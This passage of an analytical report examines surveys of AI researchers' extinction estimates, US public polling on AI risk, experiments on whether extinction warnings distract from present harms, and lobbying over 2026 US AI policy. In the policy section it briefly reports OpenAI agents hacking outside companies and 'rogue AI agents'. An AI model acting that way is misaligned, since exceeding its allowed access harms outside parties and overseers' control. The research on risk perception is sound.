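Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If the true share among everyone invited was only 20%, worried researchers would have had to respond about two and a half times as often as the rest (28% compared with 12%) for response bias to produce even the 38% figure. That would be a very large gap, given that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress".

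In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace gives more reasons to doubt a gap that large. People could look at three pages of questions before answering any, and only the third page mentioned extinction. About 15% of those who looked left without answering, many of them probably before they reached that page. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate, and people who had been undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of it. These gaps are much smaller than two and a half to one, but they are differences by sex and place of education, so they can't rule out a larger gap by opinion.

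Grace's best evidence comes from a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% called it a particular interest, so the AI safety community can't have made up much of the sample. The median probability of extinction or similar was also 5% among people who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", so excluding everyone with more than a passing interest wouldn't change the median.

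This answers the charge that activists inflated the result, but it also raises doubt about how much thought went into the answers. People who ticked "very little" might not remember ever thinking about the subject, yet they gave a probability for the end of humanity. If their median is the same as everyone else's, the 5% looks less like the considered judgement of experts and more like what a technically educated person writes when asked for a number in a survey.

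O'Donovan and colleagues provide less evidence on this point. They acknowledge some self-selection but report no comparison of people who replied with people who didn't. Grace's criticism of them is slightly unfair in one respect. AI Impacts says they don't appear to report any effort to reduce non-response bias, but they did send two reminders. A survey about responsibility from a university department that studies science and society might have appealed to researchers who care about social harms, but nobody has tested this.

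### The argument over wording

O'Donovan and colleagues object to the method of AI Impacts' survey more than to its sample. They say it treats AI researchers as people with privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability hides the variety of researchers' concerns. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a similar objection, that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that extinction is a serious possibility. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined to take part. Grace thinks refusals like his are rare. Based on what she calls a tiny informal poll, she guesses that such opinions might account for up to 10% of the people who didn't respond.

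The critics are right that wording matters a lot. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the full account of the 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. When the question was instead about machines being able to take over every occupation, the date for a 50% chance moved to 2116. A machine that does every task better can presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap comes largely from the wording.

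The answers on extinction varied less, but they were inconsistent. AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question. The median answer was 5% for the plain version, which about half received, and also 5% for a version about the next 100 years. The median was 10% for the third version, which was about extinction or similar disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. That is only one of the ways it could happen, so it can't be more probable than the outcome from any cause. Describing a particular cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine.

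In the FAQ, Grace says there is little reason to consider the numbers highly reliable, but she gives two reasons for collecting them. The first is that people used to say nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and even rough answers show that this is false. The second is that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and she thinks the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than those of whoever happens to be in charge. The first reason is hard to dispute. The second depends on researchers knowing more than other people about the long-term effects of AI, and people can be experts in building a technology without being experts in predicting its effects on the world.

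The critics' question is also biased, because asking people to name one worry leaves out everything they would have put second. It favours risks that come to mind quickly, whereas AI Impacts asks directly about extinction, which some respondents might never have thought of. The critics' question probably understates how seriously researchers take extinction, and AI Impacts' question may overstate it. Together, the results suggest that the typical researcher gives extinction a low but far from negligible probability and worries more about something else.

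### Has opinion moved?

Grace reported in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the median stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2022. It was still 5% on most versions of the question in 2023. Another group, Zhang and colleagues, asked a similar question in 2022 and found a median of 2%. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, over half of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median has apparently doubled.

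The change may be much smaller than that sounds. People who estimate probabilities like round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or exactly 10%. If 51 people out of 100 say 5% and 49 say 10%, the median is 5%, but it rises to 10% if two people switch from 5% to 10%. In 2023 the share who gave 10% or more was 38% on one version of the question and already 51% on another. A share just over half would be a substantial rise from 38% but almost no change from 51%. Alexander, who reports the result, quotes only words that all three versions had in common, so the quotation doesn't show which version was used.

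Another result from 2024 is easier to interpret. According to Alexander, 72% of respondents said society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it does, and most of them were academics without a company affiliation. When AI Impacts compared industry researchers with academics in 2023, the median was at least 5% in both groups, which supports his claim that the worry isn't confined to companies with something to sell.

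O'Donovan and colleagues describe three other surveys, none of which asked for a probability of extinction. Luye Bao and colleagues (2025) grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9%, were "ambivalent", seeing both high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6% were positive, 9.5% were sceptical and 0.2% were indifferent. The Pew Research Center's survey of 1,013 AI experts found them more optimistic than the American public but just as keen on more regulation. In the AAAI's survey of 475 members, 77% would rather design systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than pursue AGI directly.

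These results fit the AI Impacts surveys better than the public argument between people who call AI a catastrophe and people who call it a boon. The largest group in the field is ambivalent and has very few famous spokespeople, probably because mixed views make poor headlines.

### The people who lead the AI safety community

In February 2026, the organisers of an upcoming summit of people prominent in work on existential risk and AI safety asked attendees to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to have their answers published gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Their median is five times the researchers' median in 2023 and about two and a half times the researchers' 2024 median of 10%.

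The question didn't limit the cause to AI, so some of the 25% might reflect the risk of nuclear war or a pandemic, though its 2100 deadline should have lowered the answers. The leaders also answered two years after the researchers, following another period of rapid progress. The invitation list determined much of the result. One critic within the effective altruism movement complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas and had then published their agreement as a finding. The critic called the exercise mostly "an amplification of existing voices" and guessed that the group represented about 30% of the thinking on AI safety.

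A public event at Harvard shows how far an interested audience can differ from AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that organisers asked the audience an adapted version of AI Impacts' question before the event began. The median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median. The wording had changed slightly and more than two years had passed, but most of the difference must come from who chose to attend. The result also supports Grace's survey. If concern about AI risk had drawn in most of her respondents, their answers would presumably have been closer to those of the Harvard audience.

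Still, the safety leaders are closer to other researchers than a comparison of medians implies. In 2023 the plain version of AI Impacts' question had a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%. Half the researchers surveyed gave 5% or less, so the more worried half must have averaged between 27% and 32%, which is close to the safety leaders' median. The leaders' view is common among researchers, but they express it as if few researchers were less worried.

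### What surveys from 2025 and 2026 add

Every large survey so far predates the systems of 2025 and 2026, and researchers can change their minds quickly. Between 2022 and 2023, their estimate of when machines would outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier. No known survey since 2024 has used AI Impacts' question on extinction with a comparable sample, but there is newer evidence of other kinds.

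The most ambitious study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts judged that, if the world carried on as usual, 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. They judged that five risks would still exceed 10% with practical precautions in place: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

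Those numbers cover milder outcomes than AI Impacts' 5%, although they look far more alarming. A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a bad enough cyberattack could cause those losses without killing anybody. The five risks are the more useful result, because the experts grouped harms that critics of the AI safety community stress, such as unemployment and environmental damage, with harms the community itself stresses. They evidently didn't think they had to choose between the two sets of concerns.

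The danger that AI will start to improve itself dominated the warnings of autumn 2026, but researchers were still split on it a year earlier. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers who worked at leading laboratories or had published on the subject. They disagreed about the risks, the timing, and whether an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one ever faster, is possible at all. According to the paper, many consider the automation of AI research the field's most urgent risk, and many reject the idea of an explosion.

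Expert panels on wider questions are similarly divided. In a 2026 survey of 350 experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, 46% expected that only a few actors would be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, and 54% expected that dozens of countries and other groups would. Hardly anyone chose an answer in between. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median expert on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025 thought that by 2040 AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century", which is a very large effect but one that other technologies have had. The institute surveyed the panel again in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The panel includes economists and professional forecasters, so it isn't a substitute for a survey of AI researchers.

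Researchers may have become more worried. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. In the 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, four in ten respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed (Tech Brew, 2025). The two surveys asked different questions. Someone can oppose developing AI as quickly as possible without wanting to slow down, so the real shift may be larger than the rise from 40% to over 50%. It could also be smaller if the surveys sampled different kinds of researcher.

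One academic's recollection suggests why opinions might have moved. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes an October 2026 meeting organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. Academics there were more reluctant than others to speculate, which the paper attributes to the "AI winters", when the field lost its reputation after promising too much. But the writer thinks speculation is now hardly necessary, because it has become very hard to find a task that AI researchers are sure AI won't be able to do soon. According to the paper, some researchers say AI will surpass humans at every cognitive task before long and "otherwise seem to live their lives as before".

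### Typical claims and outliers

The table compares some well-known estimates with the closest survey result. Alexander gives the figures for Hinton, Christiano and Kokotajlo. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Nanda, and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports the departing Anthropic researcher's estimate.

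| Estimate | Closest survey result | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind: at least 10% for extinction | Over half gave at least 10% (2024) | Typical |
| Geoffrey Hinton: 10% to 50% | Over half gave at least 10% (2024) | Typical at the lower end |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic: over 10% within ten years | Median of 5% within 100 years (2023) | Much sooner than typical |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher: 50% soon after human-level AI | Safety leaders' median of 25% by 2100 (2026) | High even among safety leaders |
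| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI: about 80% | Safety leaders' median of 25% by 2100 (2026) | Outlier |

The public claims and the survey answers are less comparable than they look in the table. AI Impacts asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a respondent could give 10% while expecting people to survive under the control of machines. Nanda and Coxon spoke only of extinction, so their claims are somewhat stronger than the survey answers beside them. Christiano's estimate applies only if human-level AI arrives, so he could give a lower figure for the century as a whole.

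Prominent voices differ from other AI researchers more clearly in how soon they think disaster could come than in how likely they think it is. Nanda calls his own figure "ridiculously high", but by that standard so were the figures given by more than half of the researchers in the 2024 survey. Giving extinction a 10% chance within ten years was much more unusual, at least in 2023. Since then the warnings have become more urgent but vaguer. In September 2026 Christiano joined OpenAI's board and wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Surveys can't show how many researchers agree with him unless they ask about a specific period and probability.

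Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, hold an even more extreme view. Even most of the 59 safety leaders expected humanity to survive the century, though some may have assumed that nobody would build superhuman AI.

The 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority is one of the milder claims, and it seems close to mainstream opinion, since 72% of researchers later said they wanted more emphasis on safety research. It is unrepresentative only when people take it to mean that researchers worry most about extinction.

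Confident promises about AI were also unrepresentative at the time of the surveys. In the AAAI survey, 76% of members thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, so a company head who promised AGI by that route would have been an outlier. But the AAAI published that result in early 2025, and it may be a poor guide to what the same people think now.

Some researchers worry that people expect too much of AI, a concern that hardly any famous person represents. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, up to 17% of replies raised some form of it, such as hype, public misunderstanding, use where it makes no sense, or blind trust, compared with at most 12% for existential risk and related worries. Researchers in companies named hype more often than others did (7% against 4%), even though their employers are often accused of producing it. Fewer researchers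 probably have these worries now, because AI has progressed since 2024 and a more capable system is harder to overestimate, but blind trust could well have become a bigger problem.

People who dismiss the danger of extinction often make one of two claims. LeCun says he isn't worried, and many researchers may feel the same, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can easily worry more about something else. Some technology enthusiasts call the danger a fantasy, which means putting the chance at practically zero. In every AI Impacts survey since 2016, at least half the researchers have put it at 5% or more. The medians don't show how many of the others would say zero, so a sizeable number may hold the dismissive view, but it is wrong to present it as the opinion of the field. Sacks's remark about panic is also wrong if he meant it to cover experts as well as the public, since most of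 the researchers who want more work on safety are also optimistic about AI.

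## Do prominent warnings change what the public believes?

When David Sacks complains of a panic about AI, he assumes that someone's warnings caused it. Experiments give this some support, since people rate AI as somewhat more capable of causing extinction just after reading headlines about that risk. They give little support to the complaint that such warnings make people care less about present harms. Polls show that many Americans are worried about AI, but the rise in worry doesn't follow the warnings closely enough to show that the warnings caused it.

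### Why coverage and worry can rise together

Claims about agenda-setting and framing both compare what happened with what would have happened under different coverage. Agenda-setting means that people would rank AI lower among their country's problems if the news had covered it less. Framing means that they would judge AI differently if the same article had stressed lost jobs instead of extinction.

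A graph of coverage and worry rising together is weak evidence that the coverage caused the worry. Editors may run more stories because readers are already worried. ChatGPT could have increased both at once, by giving reporters something to write about and readers something to try. People who worry about AI may also choose to read more about it, so a survey that finds heavy readers more anxious can't show whether the reading or the worry came first.

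Researchers can avoid these problems by deciding at random who reads what. With enough participants, the groups start out much alike, so a clear difference afterwards probably comes from what they read.

### A test of the distraction claim

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Many critics of the AI safety community agree that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes. But it could also draw attention to those harms, because someone alarmed by one danger of a technology may start to notice others.

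Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and balanced the samples by gender and ideology. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

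In their first experiment, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various problems. They realised that this question might mix up how likely a problem is with how serious it would be. In May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons to rate separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they put all three questions to 4,800 Americans.

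The table shows how reading the extinction headlines changed the average ratings.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
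| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few would look significant by luck, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

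The extinction headlines raised the perceived danger of catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven changes in ratings of present harms were also increases, though only one was statistically significant. If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, those ratings should have fallen.

The exception was the second experiment's drop of 0.42, which narrowly missed statistical significance. It is one of the larger changes in the table, plausibly because a biased hiring system may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the drop did not recur in the third experiment, which had more participants and had each rate every statement instead of one picked at random. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points out of ten, so a small distraction effect is still possible.

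Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones. That caution is justified because the ratings measure how dangerous people think AI is, and someone can rate a danger highly without worrying about it.

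### What one set of headlines can't show

Participants answered within minutes of reading, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted a week. Years of coverage could have a much larger effect if each warning adds to the last, or a smaller one if people get used to them. By 2024 the control group had also lived through more than a year of news about AI and extinction, so the experiments measured only the effect of five more headlines. Some people's views may already have shifted so far that more headlines could change them little.

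Survey ratings are also a limited test of the distraction claim, because a participant can give ten out of ten to every risk, but an editor has limited space. If a newspaper has room for ten stories a week about AI's dangers and gives three to extinction, its readers will see fewer stories about bias than they otherwise might, even if the extinction stories don't make them care less about it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly accepts the experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but leaves open whether warnings about the future divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

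Existential risk appeared in only about 7% of the press articles that reported harm from AI between 2022 and 2024, so in the press, at least, it did not crowd out other subjects.

### Earlier tests of news items

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of existential risk, had run simpler tests in December 2022 and April 2023. In the second round, 350 Americans each read or watched one of seven news items, 50 people per item. They answered the same questions before and after, which included ranking three events that might cause human extinction within a century.

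After reading an article from *The Economist*, 52% of people placed AI higher in their answers, compared with only about 30% of those who saw either of two Fox News items. Average estimates of the chance of extinction rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. The largest rise followed the *TIME* article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for shutting down AI development. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a ten-point scale.

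These effects look larger than those Hoes and Gilardi found, but the design probably exaggerates them. The Observatory describes no control group, and people who answer a question, read an alarming article and then answer the question again can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for. With only 50 people per item, each percentage has a margin of error of about 14 points, so most of the differences between items could be due to chance.

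Before the Observatory's participants had read any of the news items, 6.9% named AI as a possible cause of extinction in December 2022 and 12.3% did so in April 2023. The Observatory calls this growth of 178%, but it is 78%. The Observatory suggests that coverage of ChatGPT was responsible, which is plausible, but the pause letter had also come out in March.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

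The Observatory thought trusted outlets and well-known speakers might be more persuasive. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *TIME*, compared with about 58% for Fox News, and several of the more effective items featured a professor or another well-known person. But the items differed in many other ways. For example, one of the Fox News items was a video about the White House responding to concerns, rather than a warning.

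No known study has given people the same warning about AI and changed only the name attached to it. This is the experiment most needed to assess the complaint about a few voices. Researchers could randomly attribute one paragraph to Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman, an unknown professor or nobody, and compare what readers believed. If the name made no difference, fame would still help a warning reach people but wouldn't make it more convincing.

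It isn't obvious whether prominent warnings change what the public believes, especially when they come from the heads of AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies. They might therefore dismiss a chief executive's warning as advertising, or they might take it more seriously than a campaigner's because people rarely call their own product dangerous.

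### Which messages people say would move them

People can believe a warning without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI might lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Trippenbach and Scala have an interest in the answer because they work for the Seismic Foundation, the group of marketing veterans concerned with AI safety. The paper is openly meant to find ways to mobilise the public behind stricter rules.

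The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling, so a typical participant saw each message about three times.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the weakest, and existential risk scored lowest overall. According to the paper's summary, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

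This method ranks messages well but can't show whether any of them work. Participants had to pick favourites and least compelling messages even if all 18 moved them or none did. The study didn't count signatures or phone calls. Trippenbach and colleagues have good evidence that messages about jobs are more appealing than messages about existential risk, but they go too far when they call the latter ineffective.

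Some researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. These are well-known findings in psychology, but they acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that people respond to warnings about AI in the same ways.

The result is more credible because it must have been unwelcome to people who themselves fear extinction. But a foundation that communicates about AI benefits from showing that a different kind of campaign would work better.

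### Many believe it, few put it first

National polls suggest that warnings about extinction have spread the belief that AI could cause it, or at least matched a belief people already held, without making AI a priority for most voters. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from around the start of June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues.

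A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. Only about 2% both expected extinction and ranked AI that highly, so most of the 6% who ranked AI in their top two must have had other reasons. If agenda-setting means getting people to treat extinction as a leading issue, it had largely failed by summer 2026.

The share of Americans who fear extinction depends heavily on how the question is worded. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reported that 53% told YouGov in October 2025 that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In September 2026, 73% told Quinnipiac University Poll they were concerned that future systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The Quinnipiac question is easy to say yes to, even for someone who is only somewhat concerned about a potential threat. A person might also say yes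 because the outcome would be terrible, while thinking it very unlikely.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, treats the 73% as people who believe there is a risk, which is reasonable as long as the figure isn't mistaken for a forecast. He also warns against polls of volunteers who sign up online. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but the Pew Research Center found only 3% when it asked a randomly recruited panel the same question. YouGov's respondents are volunteers, so changes in its figures over time are more trustworthy than the figures themselves.

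### What has changed since 2021

The longest trend comes from Pew and is reported in McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Gallup (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) have also asked the same questions more than once. The table shows the percentage of American adults who gave each answer.

| Answer | Source | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
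|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | McClain and Park | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | | | 40 | | 31 | 39 |
| AI will mean fewer jobs in 20 years | McClain and Park | | | | 64 | | 71 |
| AI will mean fewer jobs in ten years | Gallup | | | | 75 | 73 | 79 |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | Quinnipiac University Poll | | | | | 56 | 70 |

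In Pew's polls, general concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly changed since. In Gallup's, it fell and then recovered. Expectations of job losses have risen in all three sets of polls.

YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. The share who were at least somewhat concerned was 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, and rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, according to YouGov (2025). If the 2025 polls were about as large as the 2024 poll, which had 1,110 respondents, sampling error could account for four or five points of the change.

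Most Americans favour regulation. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% said they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Asked about the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026) and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) report similar results from another poll, in which eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Each poll measured opinion at only one point in time, so these results can't show whether support has grown.

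### Rival explanations

Prominent warnings could explain the jump in public concern in 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement made headlines. ChatGPT's release a few months earlier could also explain it. If warnings were the main cause, concern might have kept rising as more of them followed, but Pew's overall figure stayed within two points for three years.

The warnings of September 2026 come closer to a test of whether warnings change public opinion. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8 with a public warning, and others followed within days. Late that month, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, slightly fewer than the 55% in March. But a question about daily life is a poor way to detect new fears of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns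 are rising quickly* (2026), published the same month, reported growing concern in the United States, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found worry rising in Britain after a week of warnings.

**Personal users** of AI seem to be more worried about it than non-users. In an early YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of adults who have tried a major AI tool has since risen from 50% in November 2024 to 72%. If becoming a frequent user added 26 points of worry, a 22-point increase in users would raise the national share who are concerned by up to six points, about as much as YouGov's figure on extinction rose.

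It is more likely that people interested in AI both use it and read about its dangers than that using it makes them worry. Political differences also count against use as the cause. YouGov (2026) found that 18% of very liberal Americans used AI regularly, compared with 28% of very conservative ones. Yet YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who feared extinction from AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

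That split is hard to explain if warnings simply frighten whoever hears them. Pew's average has held steady despite a similar shift between the parties. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) notes that Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI in 2021 and 2023, but the two parties were level by 2025. Roser reports that by 2026, 56% of Democrats were mainly concerned, compared with 49% of Republicans. People may take their cue from their own side, and Republicans have a reason to worry less when a Republican administration's adviser calls the fears a panic. If so, the speaker's identity matters a good deal, but nobody has tested this directly.

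**News about jobs** has better support than the other explanations, at least since 2024, because three pollsters found the same rise. The rise was especially steep among young people. McClain and Park found that the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years, while the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% to 55%. But people aged 50 to 64 also became slightly more likely to expect job losses, even as their general concern fell from 56% to 47%. This explanation also overlaps partly with the first, since company heads have made some of the best-known predictions about lost jobs.

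**The incidents of 2026** are even harder to separate from the warnings, because people who warned about AI that year were often talking about things AI had just done. Quinnipiac's September poll, for example, followed what the pollsters called "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". Even so, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

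Polls that sample new people each time can't show who changed their mind. It is better to survey the same people again, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center did in the summer of 2026. Of the 1,320 adults it questioned, 1,241 had also taken part in its survey that February and March (*AI W38 Topline*, 2026). If researchers also recorded which warnings, layoffs and incidents each person had heard about in between, they could see whether people who heard a warning became more worried than similar people who didn't.

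## Do prominent voices change policy?

A warning can influence a government even if it does not change public opinion. Influence on policy can mean getting to speak to officials, getting them to take up an issue, or changing what they decide. In the United States in 2026, the heads of AI companies had plenty of access to officials, and their warnings helped put the pace of AI development on the agenda. But the government's strongest measures followed news of what AI systems could do, and by early December Congress had not passed any of the rules the company heads had asked for.

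### Who gets into the room

On September 29, President Trump had lunch at the White House with the leaders of several of the largest technology companies, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump and the executives signed an agreement on AI safety, and he said he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee it. In June, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had joined Trump at a G7 meeting in France, as shown in a photograph in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

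Other people reach officials too. In mid-September, Bernie Sanders arranged for experts to brief fellow senators, and House Democrats met privately to discuss AI, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). AI safety donors can also reach officials less publicly, through people they trained or funded who now work in the federal government. A junior official who drafts a bill could influence it more than a famous scientist who testifies about it, though officials who once held a donor's grant don't necessarily do what the donor wants.

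We can't infer from these examples who is over-represented, because reporters write about newsworthy meetings. A fairer measure would start from complete lists of congressional witnesses, donor-funded fellows and meetings with ministers, and compare each list with a baseline. It would still give an hour of testimony the same weight as a phone call to the president.

### The calls that stopped a signing

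Calls from prominent figures seem to have helped delay an executive order on AI in May. Trump had planned to sign an order letting AI companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that on May 21 Trump postponed the signing after calls from David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, when executives were already on their way to the ceremony. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary vetting would turn into licensing.

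That same week, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, had published a letter urging the president to test and approve powerful models before release. Sacks got his way, although Bannon is far better known to the public.

On June 2 Trump signed a narrower order. In Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), an unnamed source credited Sacks with shortening the review period to 30 days and keeping it voluntary when some officials wanted it mandatory. Sacks and a White House economic adviser, Ryan Baasch, also pushed for a sentence stating that the order did not authorise mandatory licensing.

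This is the clearest case of successful lobbying in 2026, but the callers may have changed less than it seems. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares the order with a leaked draft. The draft was already voluntary, and the main difference was the cut from 90 days to 30. Most of the major developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release. Trump had also disliked the order, according to Axios, so the callers may have confirmed his opinion rather than changed it.

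### Did speakers or events move officials?

The order of events in 2026 helps to separate the effect of warnings from the effect of incidents and new capabilities.

| Date | Warning, incident or new capability | US government action |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic reveals the hacking ability of its Mythos model | |
| May 21 | | Trump postpones the order on testing models |
| June 2 | | Trump signs a narrower order |
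| June 10 | Dario Amodei asks for mandatory tests and a power to block models | |
| June 12 | | The administration makes Anthropic withdraw two models |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its agents hacked outside companies | |
| July 28 | AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | |
| Early August | | The administration reportedly completes a voluntary testing framework |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for slower development | |
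| September 29 | | Trump and company heads sign a voluntary accord |
| November 30 | Amodei and OpenAI's leaders propose new limits | |

The Mythos model clearly changed the administration's thinking. Fortune (2026) described a "head-spinning policy pirouette" in May, when an administration that had scorned AI safety rules began to consider oversight. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called an urgent meeting with financial executives about the model. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent privately complained that AI policy was moving too slowly. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was receptive to Bessent and helped reopen communication with Anthropic.

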